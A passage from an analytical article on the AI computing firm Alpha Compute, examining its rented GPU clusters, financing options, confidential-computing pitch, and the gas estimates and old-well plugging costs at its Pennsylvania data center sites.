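The company is worth much more on its books than on the stock market. In June it reported unaudited figures of $79.2 million in assets and $44.4 million in liabilities, leaving $34.8 million in equity. Leases on chips and data center space made up $34.4 million of the liabilities. Villani said the share price did not reflect the company's value. Investors may doubt that the assets would sell for their reported value, or they may expect the company to issue many more shares.

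### The chips it runs now

Alpha Compute's first large cluster, Alpha-01, contains 504 Nvidia B200 chips at a data center in Canada. The company leases the chips and rents them to an unnamed AI research laboratory for $32.2 million over two years, or about $3.65 per chip per hour. The customer pays for the full capacity whether or not it uses all of it.

The second cluster, Alpha-02, is in Sweden and has 576 chips, which the company said it owns. The June filing lists them as B200s, but Kaiser in July and Baystreet.ca's *Alpha Sinks on Contract* (2026) described them as the newer B300s. Alpha Compute signed a customer contract for the cluster on September 30, and its shares fell on October 6, the day of the Baystreet.ca report.

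A server with eight of these chips draws roughly 14 to 15 kW, so the 135 servers in the two clusters need about 2 MW. Networking and cooling might bring the total to 2.5 MW. The Tioga County campus would draw 80 to 100 times as much power.

Alpha-01 is also the best evidence of what the company earns from renting out chips. The August market update carried by Webull gives cash figures for July, and the contract terms explain most of them.

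| Alpha-01 in July 2026 | Amount |
|---|---:|
| One month of the $32.2 million contract | $1,342,000 |
| Monthly credit for the customer's prepayment | −$269,000 |
| Cash the customer should have paid | $1,073,000 |
| Cash the company reported receiving | $1,074,000 or $1,084,000 |
| Cash the company paid out | $1,251,000 |

The company gives two slightly different figures for its receipts, both close to what the contract implies. The table uses the $6.45 million prepayment from the August update. In July, Kaiser had put the prepayment at $7.5 million. That figure would have lowered the monthly payment to $1,029,000, and it fits the reported receipts less well.

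The company spent more cash on the cluster than the cluster brought in because the customer had already paid part of the price. Without the prepayment credit, the cluster would have made about $91,000 in July, or 7% of contract revenue. Levitt said the company aimed for margins of 20% to 25% on its leasing deals. July was an early month, so costs may fall. If they don't, the two-year contract will leave the company with only about $2.2 million.

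The company also owns 60% of Gamee, a gaming business that made $57,000 in July before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. Gamee and Alpha-01 together would contribute $148,000 a month, less than the $235,000 a month in interest on the sellers' loan for the Tioga County site. The Swedish cluster could cover the difference, but the company also has to pay for executives, lawyers and other overhead.

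### What the whole campus would cost

CFi.CN reported about $500 million in further spending on the campus, or $2.5 million per megawatt. Data center buildings in the United States have recently cost around $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, including cooling and electrical systems but not chips.

The earlier estimates for turbines and wells add up to $476 million, with no spare turbines. That would use up nearly all of the reported $500 million budget before the company put up a building. CFi.CN doesn't break down the budget, which may cover only the power supply or a small first phase of the campus.

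The next table uses the low end of the range for buildings, because the on-site power plant would replace some of the usual backup equipment. It assumes 100,000 B300 chips, each using 2 kilowatts including cooling, and a cost of $55,000 per chip, including servers and networking.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---:|
| Land and gas rights | Price in the term sheet | $55 million |
| Turbines and wells | No spare turbines | $476 million |
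| Buildings, cooling and electrical systems | $10 million per MW | $2.0 billion |
| Chips, servers and networking | 100,000 chips at $55,000 | $5.5 billion |
| Total | | About $8.0 billion |

This is close to the $7.6 billion that Epoch AI's figures for Amazon's Berwick site imply. The total could easily change by $1 billion or $2 billion depending on chip prices and the number of chips per megawatt.

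Alpha Compute might not have to buy the chips, because many data center owners rent powered buildings to tenants who bring their own computers. In that case the company would need about $2.5 billion. It could also build in stages. A first stage of 10 MW would power about 5,000 chips and cost roughly $375 million for the chips and buildings, or $100 million if a tenant supplied the chips.

### Borrowing without issuing shares

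Alpha Compute wants to grow without relying mainly on new shares. It buys chips through a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that owns the chips and owes the debt on them. Kaiser said that Alpha Compute pays a deposit of 20% to 30% and lenders supply the rest.

These loans are non-recourse, which protects the parent company, but Alpha Compute would still need to find money for the deposit. A 20 percent deposit on $500 million would be $100 million, about twenty times the company's market value. For a campus full of chips, the deposit would be around $1.6 billion.

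Lenders would also find the campus harder to seize and sell than a rack of servers. They can move chips to another data center, but a half-drilled well or an empty building in rural Pennsylvania has few other uses. Lenders to an unfinished campus would depend on Alpha Compute to complete it, and the company has never built a power plant or drilled a gas well.

A joint venture could supply the missing money. A richer partner, such as a gas producer or an infrastructure fund, would put cash into a jointly owned company, and Alpha Compute would contribute the site. Alpha Compute would issue no shares of its own, but it would give up most of the project. If lenders covered 80% of the $2.5 billion cost of everything except chips, the owners would have to supply about $500 million. If the partners valued the site at $25 million, Alpha Compute would own 5% of the campus.

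That might still be a good result for a company worth $5 million. The partner, rather than Alpha Compute, would then decide when to drill, what to build and whether to go ahead.

### Why lenders want an outside tenant

The campus needs a customer that will pay for its power and computing space for long enough to repay the loans. Developers call this customer the offtaker. Lenders want an offtaker that can afford the payments and has promised to make them even if its own plans change.

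Alpha Compute itself is the only committed customer for the Tioga County campus. At the company's estimate of 5.85 cents per kilowatt-hour, power for the full 200 MW would cost $102 million a year. In July, Levitt estimated that the company's revenue was running at $21 million to $23 million a year. If the Swedish chips earned as much per hour as the Canadian ones, they would add about $18 million a year. The power bill alone would still be about two and a half times the company's total revenue.

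The commitment therefore adds almost nothing to a loan application. Alpha Compute could pay the campus only if it found enough customers of its own, so the lender would be relying on those customers. Without them, both the campus and Alpha Compute, its only tenant, would run out of money.

Hut 8, a bitcoin mining company that moved into AI data centers, has a stronger commitment from a tenant. In December 2025 it announced a 15-year, $7 billion lease with the cloud company Fluidstack for 245 MW at its River Bend campus in Louisiana. Fluidstack is a young company, so the most valuable part of the deal for a lender was probably Google's agreement to cover the rent if Fluidstack didn't. Hut 8 expected banks to finance up to 85% of the project's cost.

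Hut 8's rent comes to about $1.9 million per megawatt a year. At that rate, a tenant for all 200 MW in Tioga County would pay about $380 million a year, enough to make a $2.5 billion campus look attractive to lenders. But Hut 8 had experience running large sites that use a lot of power, and Alpha Compute would have to persuade a similar tenant that its gas wells and turbines would work.

Its contract with the AI laboratory in Canada has some of the same strengths, since the customer pays for the full capacity and paid part of the price in advance, but it lasts only two years. Kaiser said newer negotiations were mostly for contracts of four or five years, about the life of the chips. Lenders to a gas field and power plant would probably want a longer commitment, because those assets take longer to pay for themselves.

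### What the company has in its favor

The sellers' loan lets Alpha Compute take control of a $55 million property for $8 million in cash. That is still a lot for this buyer, but it is within reach, unlike $55 million. If the company closed the purchase, it could show a prospective tenant a site it owned, with gas underneath.

Lenders have also backed the company before. Kaiser cited a $31.9 million non-recourse facility and said another lender was reviewing about $43 million for a further set of chips. She argued that debt investors had begun to treat AI computing as a normal asset, with billions of dollars in similar loans across the industry. The company's own loans show that it can finance a cluster that has a customer. But the first 10 MW in Tioga County would hold roughly nine or ten times as many chips as either existing cluster, and would also need a new building and power supply.

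The company's strongest commercial argument is demand for confidential computing. Ordinary encryption protects data while a computer stores or sends it, but the computer has to decrypt the data to work on it. Confidential computing does that work inside a protected part of the processor, which is meant to keep out even the machine's owner. Before sending any data, the customer can check which software is running by using a report signed by the hardware, a process called attestation.

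Hospitals, banks and government agencies could use this to run AI on records they can't hand to an outside company. Kaiser said compliance departments that had blocked AI projects were now approving them because of it. She expects customers to pay extra for it. The intended customers for the Pennsylvania campus include government and military users.

Kaiser overstated the technology's strength when she called the privacy guarantee a mathematical proof. Attestation depends on keys stored in the hardware staying secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail, which used inexpensive equipment attached to a server's memory to extract such keys from Intel and AMD systems. With the keys, they could fake the attestation reports that protect work on Nvidia chips. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a data center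 operator has. Confidential computing still makes spying much harder, but customers would need to trust the operator to some extent.

Larger competitors, including Microsoft and Google, also offer confidential computing on Nvidia chips. Kaiser responded that their cloud services still involve third parties, while Alpha Compute can give a customer direct access to the hardware. That may appeal to some buyers, but government agencies also tend to require security certifications and a long operating record, which favor the big cloud companies.

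Alpha Compute's published sales pipeline doesn't show how strong demand is. In July, Kaiser said deals in final negotiations could bring in $200 million a year. A month later, the company put its pipeline above $1.5 billion, but this was the total value of possible contracts "at varying stages of qualification". Five years of revenue at the July rate would total $1 billion, so much of the apparent growth could come from the change in definition. Neither figure represents signed contracts, and the company has not said how much of either, if any, is for Pennsylvania.

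## The second Pennsylvania site, and how the company's estimates changed

Alpha Compute also plans a 200 MW data center at Wilcox, an old oil and gas field in Elk County that it bought in November. Over two months the company published several estimates of the oil and gas there, the last from a named consulting firm. Wilcox is therefore the best available check on the company's energy figures.

### From the first announcement to the closing

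On September 22, the company said it had signed agreements to buy more than 300 acres with at least 75 oil and gas wells. The price included pump jacks, a maintenance shop, heavy equipment and the pipes that collect oil and gas from the wells, according to Marcellus Drilling News. The company did not name the location or the seller. It cited a historical assessment in which Halliburton, a large oilfield services company, estimated that the land held 10,000 barrels of oil per acre.

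A week later the company issued an update, then reissued it 86 minutes later. The headline of the September 29 release (Alpha Compute, 2026) put the property's oil "reserves" at 2.9 million barrels and its gas "reserves" at $100 million, enough to "Power 200MW for Data Center". Marcellus Drilling News reported that the company also disclosed a Marcellus test well, drilled but not completed, and said the well could power the campus. In the same update, the company conceded that Halliburton's figure was for oil in place, not recoverable oil.

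When the company announced the closing on November 19, it said the site covered 321 acres and had 87 shallow wells. Two wholly owned subsidiaries made the purchase, according to EconoTimes. The company also published a new gas estimate by the independent petroleum consultants Netherland, Sewell & Associates.

| Date | Figure the company published | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| September 22 | 10,000 barrels of oil per acre | Oil in place |
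| September 29 | 2.9 million barrels of oil "reserves" | Unclear, but close to all the oil in place |
| September 29 | $100 million of gas "reserves" | Unclear without a volume or a price |
| November 19 | 22.5 Bcf of gas, with a range of 14.6 to 34.6 | Gross contingent resources |
| November 19 | 430 MW of gas power | Unexplained |

### The oil figure

At 10,000 barrels an acre, 290 acres would hold exactly 2.9 million barrels. The company may have reached its "reserves" by multiplying Halliburton's figure by most of the property's acreage. If so, the estimate is correct only if nearly every barrel in the rock is recoverable.

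In old shallow oil fields, pumping alone often recovers around 10% to 20% of the oil, and injecting water to push more of it toward the wells might double that. The whole 321 acres would hold about 3.2 million barrels at Halliburton's figure, and recovering 15% of that would yield 480,000. Earlier owners have probably sold some of it already.

The $5.5 million purchase price is also a reason to doubt the figure of 2.9 million barrels. Even if the whole price had been for the oil, the company would have paid about $1.90 a barrel, while buyers commonly pay $10 or more for reserves in producing fields. A seller who believed the figure would have had little reason to accept that price.

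The wells could still bring in some money. If each of the 87 produced a quarter of a barrel a day, a plausible rate for old wells in this region, and oil sold for $60 a barrel, sales would be about $480,000 a year before costs. At that rate, producing 2.9 million barrels would take 365 years.

### How long the gas would last

Netherland, Sewell's middle estimate is 22.5 billion cubic feet of gross contingent resources, which still depend on things such as permits and money. "Gross" means that the figure covers the whole property, before subtracting royalties or anyone else's share. EconoTimes also reported the company's warnings that the figures are not reserves and don't account for the risk that commercial development never happens.

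The next table shows the three estimates divided by the gas each size of campus would burn, assuming the same heat rate used for Tioga County, 10,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour.

| Constant load | Low estimate (14.6 Bcf) | Middle estimate (22.5 Bcf) | High estimate (34.6 Bcf) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 MW | 17 years | 27 years | 41 years |
| 200 MW | 10 months | 16 months | 25 months |
| 430 MW | 5 months | 7 months | 11 months |

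The company claimed in September that the gas could power 200 MW, but its headline did not give a duration. The claim was true in a sense, because any amount of gas can power 200 MW for some length of time. Running the campus at that load for ten years would require 169 Bcf, about five times the high estimate.

The $100 million is harder to compare with the consultants' figure, because the same money buys very different amounts of gas at different prices.

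| Gas price per million Btu | Gas worth $100 million (Bcf) | Time at 200 MW |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $1 | 96 | 5.7 years |
| $2 | 48 | 2.9 years |
| $3 | 32 | 1.9 years |
| $4 | 24 | 1.4 years |

The $100 million figure matches the middle estimate of 22.5 Bcf only if the company assumed a gas price of about $4.30. At that fall's regional price of about $1, the gas would sell for only $23 million, and paying for the wells and pipes needed to produce it would use up much or all of that.

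Even the 16-month estimate is too high, because the wells could not produce the gas that fast. If the company drilled the whole property at once and the wells declined like those in the Tioga County example, producing 70% of their lifetime gas in ten years, they would average about 15 MMcf/d in the first year, enough for 64 MW, and half that in the second. On the high estimate, the first year's gas would support 98 MW, so a 200 MW campus at Wilcox would still need outside gas from its first day.

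The test well can't close that gap. A 200 MW campus burns 46 MMcf/d, far more than a normal Marcellus well produces for long. The property also has little room for a long lateral. If the 321 acres form a square, each side is about 3,700 feet. A lateral of that length, producing as much per foot as the Tioga County plan requires, would average 4.6 MMcf/d in its first year, enough to run 20 MW. If the test well is only a vertical hole, which companies often drill to sample the rock, it would produce much less until a crew added a lateral.

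### The 430 megawatts in the headline

The company promised 430 MW of natural gas power in its November headline but described only the 10 MW and 200 MW stages in the text, EconoTimes noted. The two Pennsylvania sites combined would come to 400 MW, which doesn't match the headline figure.

The 430 MW figure may have come from converting the gas estimate into a year of electricity. The high estimate of 34.6 Bcf would run 430 MW for one year at a heat rate of about 9,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour, which is normal for a simple-cycle turbine. But with three gas estimates and a wide range of possible heat rates, some combination was likely to fit. If the figure was calculated this way, it describes a plant whose own gas would last only one year, or less if the high estimate proved too optimistic.

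### The first 10 megawatts

The company's first stage is far more realistic. Ten megawatts for ten years would take about 8.4 Bcf, well below the low estimate, and a few short wells could supply it if the company drilled them in stages. The company also has some experience at this size, since its clusters in Canada and Sweden together draw perhaps 2.5 MW.

The company set a deadline of nine months after the closing, in mid-August 2027, to bring this stage online. Given the wait for new engines, it would probably have to rent generators or find used ones. The initial fuel would be liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is natural gas cooled to a liquid so that trucks can carry it.

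At an assumed delivered price of $12 per million Btu, the fuel alone for power from trucked LNG would cost 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, about twice the 5.85 cents that the company expects for all the costs of power in Tioga County. For 10 MW, the fuel would cost $10.5 million a year. Trucked LNG may be worth the price for a few months to start serving a customer, but the company would want to switch quickly to its own gas or a pipeline.

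The buildings in the November plan also fit the first stage much better than the second. The company described two data halls of about 25,000 square feet each, built to the Tier III standard, which requires that workers can service any piece of power or cooling equipment without shutting down the computers. Across both halls, 10 MW works out to 200 watts per square foot, an ordinary density, while 200 MW would work out to 4,000. Densely packed, liquid-cooled chips could push the halls well above 10 MW, but 200 MW would almost certainly require more buildings.

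The company's deadline for expanding toward 200 MW is within 18 months of the closing, or May 2028 at the latest. That leaves nine months after the first stage to add nineteen times that stage's power. The company listed permits, financing, fuel supply, equipment and construction among the factors that could affect its plans, and the fuel estimate alone makes "toward 200 MW" a very loose target.

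### What comes with 87 old wells

An oil well also brings a future expense, because its operator must eventually plug it. Plugging means clearing the hole and filling it with cement so that oil, gas and salty water can't leak into drinking water or the air. Pennsylvania has many thousands of old wells whose owners disappeared without plugging them, and the state now has to pay for the work.

DEP, the state's environmental department, must approve the transfer of a well to a new operator, who takes over the duty to plug it. EconoTimes reported that Alpha Compute was still waiting for this approval when it closed the purchase, and expected to begin producing and selling oil afterward. In Pennsylvania, a well that produces nothing for a year generally counts as abandoned, and the operator has to plug it unless DEP grants the well inactive status. The company therefore can't simply leave the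 87 wells idle while it builds a data center.

The state also requires a bond, money it can use if the operator fails to plug a well. In its report on the September 29 update, Marcellus Drilling News listed a DEP bond as still missing. The bond would be small because a 2022 state law lets an operator of conventional wells post either $2,500 per well or a single $25,000 bond for all its existing wells. For 87 wells, the single bond works out to about $287 each. Wells drilled before April 18, 1985, need no bond, and an old field may contain many of them.

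Plugging costs far more than that. The state has recently paid roughly $30,000 to $100,000 per well, depending on the depth, the condition of the hole and how easily a crew can reach it. At those prices, plugging all 87 would cost $2.6 million to $8.7 million. A private operator plugging many shallow wells on one property might pay less, perhaps $20,000 each, or $1.7 million in total. At about $63,000 per well, the total plugging cost would equal the purchase price.

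Most of this spending could wait for years if the wells keep producing. But the cost affects whether $5.5 million was cheap, and whichever subsidiary becomes the operator has to pay it. If that subsidiary ran out of money, the bond would cover very little of the work, and taxpayers would probably pay for much of the rest.

The wells could also get in the way of construction. There is one for every 3.7 acres, so they would be about 400 feet apart if evenly spaced. A single 25,000-square-foot hall could fit between them. A one-story campus of a million square feet, a reasonable size for 200 MW, would cover 23 acres and, on average, six wells. The company would have to plug those first and make sure no gas could collect under the buildings.

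Drilling into the Marcellus shale at Wilcox would also require a search for nearby wells. Before fracturing a shale well, an operator in Pennsylvania has to identify other wells within 1,000 feet of its path, because an old well can carry gas or fluid toward the surface. The search would cover a large share of the property's 87 wells, and possibly forgotten ones missing from state records. The shale lies thousands of feet below the shallow wells, which lowers the risk, but checking them would still take time.

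*Elk County commissioners hear Jones Township residents' concerns with data center project* (Secco, 2026) describes a county meeting on December 3, two weeks after the closing. Twenty-six people from Jones Township and nearby communities came to voice concerns about the data center, and another 19 waited to join by video. Secco places the project on the William H. Brawand estate in Rasselas, a Jones Township community near Wilcox. Villani had said at the closing that the company intended to hire locally, pay property taxes and support local projects.

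### Applying the Wilcox estimate to Tioga County

Netherland, Sewell's middle estimate for Wilcox works out to 70 million cubic feet of recoverable gas per acre. To run 200 MW for ten years, the Tioga County campus would need 94 million per acre from its 1,800 acres. If that land were as productive as Wilcox, it would yield 126 billion cubic feet, enough for about seven and a half years. The gas would last just under five years at Wilcox's low estimate and more than eleven years at its high estimate.

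This comparison is rough, and the Marcellus under the Tioga County site may well be richer. The Wilcox estimate might also cover more than one rock layer, while the Tioga County deal excludes the Utica. The Wilcox figure probably includes gas that wells would take several decades to produce. The ten-year claim for Tioga County could still be true, but this comparison is no reason to accept it without evidence.

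The company's choice of words is a better reason for caution. It used "reserves" in a headline, then 51 days later published an independent estimate that it said was not reserves. It named the firm behind that estimate, gave a range and included a clear warning, as a company should with such figures. Alpha Compute has published nothing comparable for the Tioga County gas, although that purchase would cost ten times as much.

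### A second campus or a replacement

In September, the company presented the Elk County project as an addition to the Tioga County project. Marcellus Drilling News described it as a "second" data center, and the company had amended the Tioga County term sheet less than two weeks earlier. A search on December 6, 2026, found no statement from the company that the Elk County site replaces the Tioga County site.

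The company described itself as the main customer for the Tioga County project, but at Wilcox it expects to offer computing capacity and power purchase agreements to others once it has initial designs. It named no customer for Wilcox in its November announcement.

The two sites would compete for the same money and the same few executives. The company already owns Wilcox and can start small there. Tioga County has more than five times as much land with gas rights, so it is the better place for a large campus that burns its own gas. Two 200 MW campuses would cost around $5 billion even if tenants supplied all the chips, and the company is unlikely to find that much. If a tenant or a richer partner commits to one site, the other could easily wait for years.
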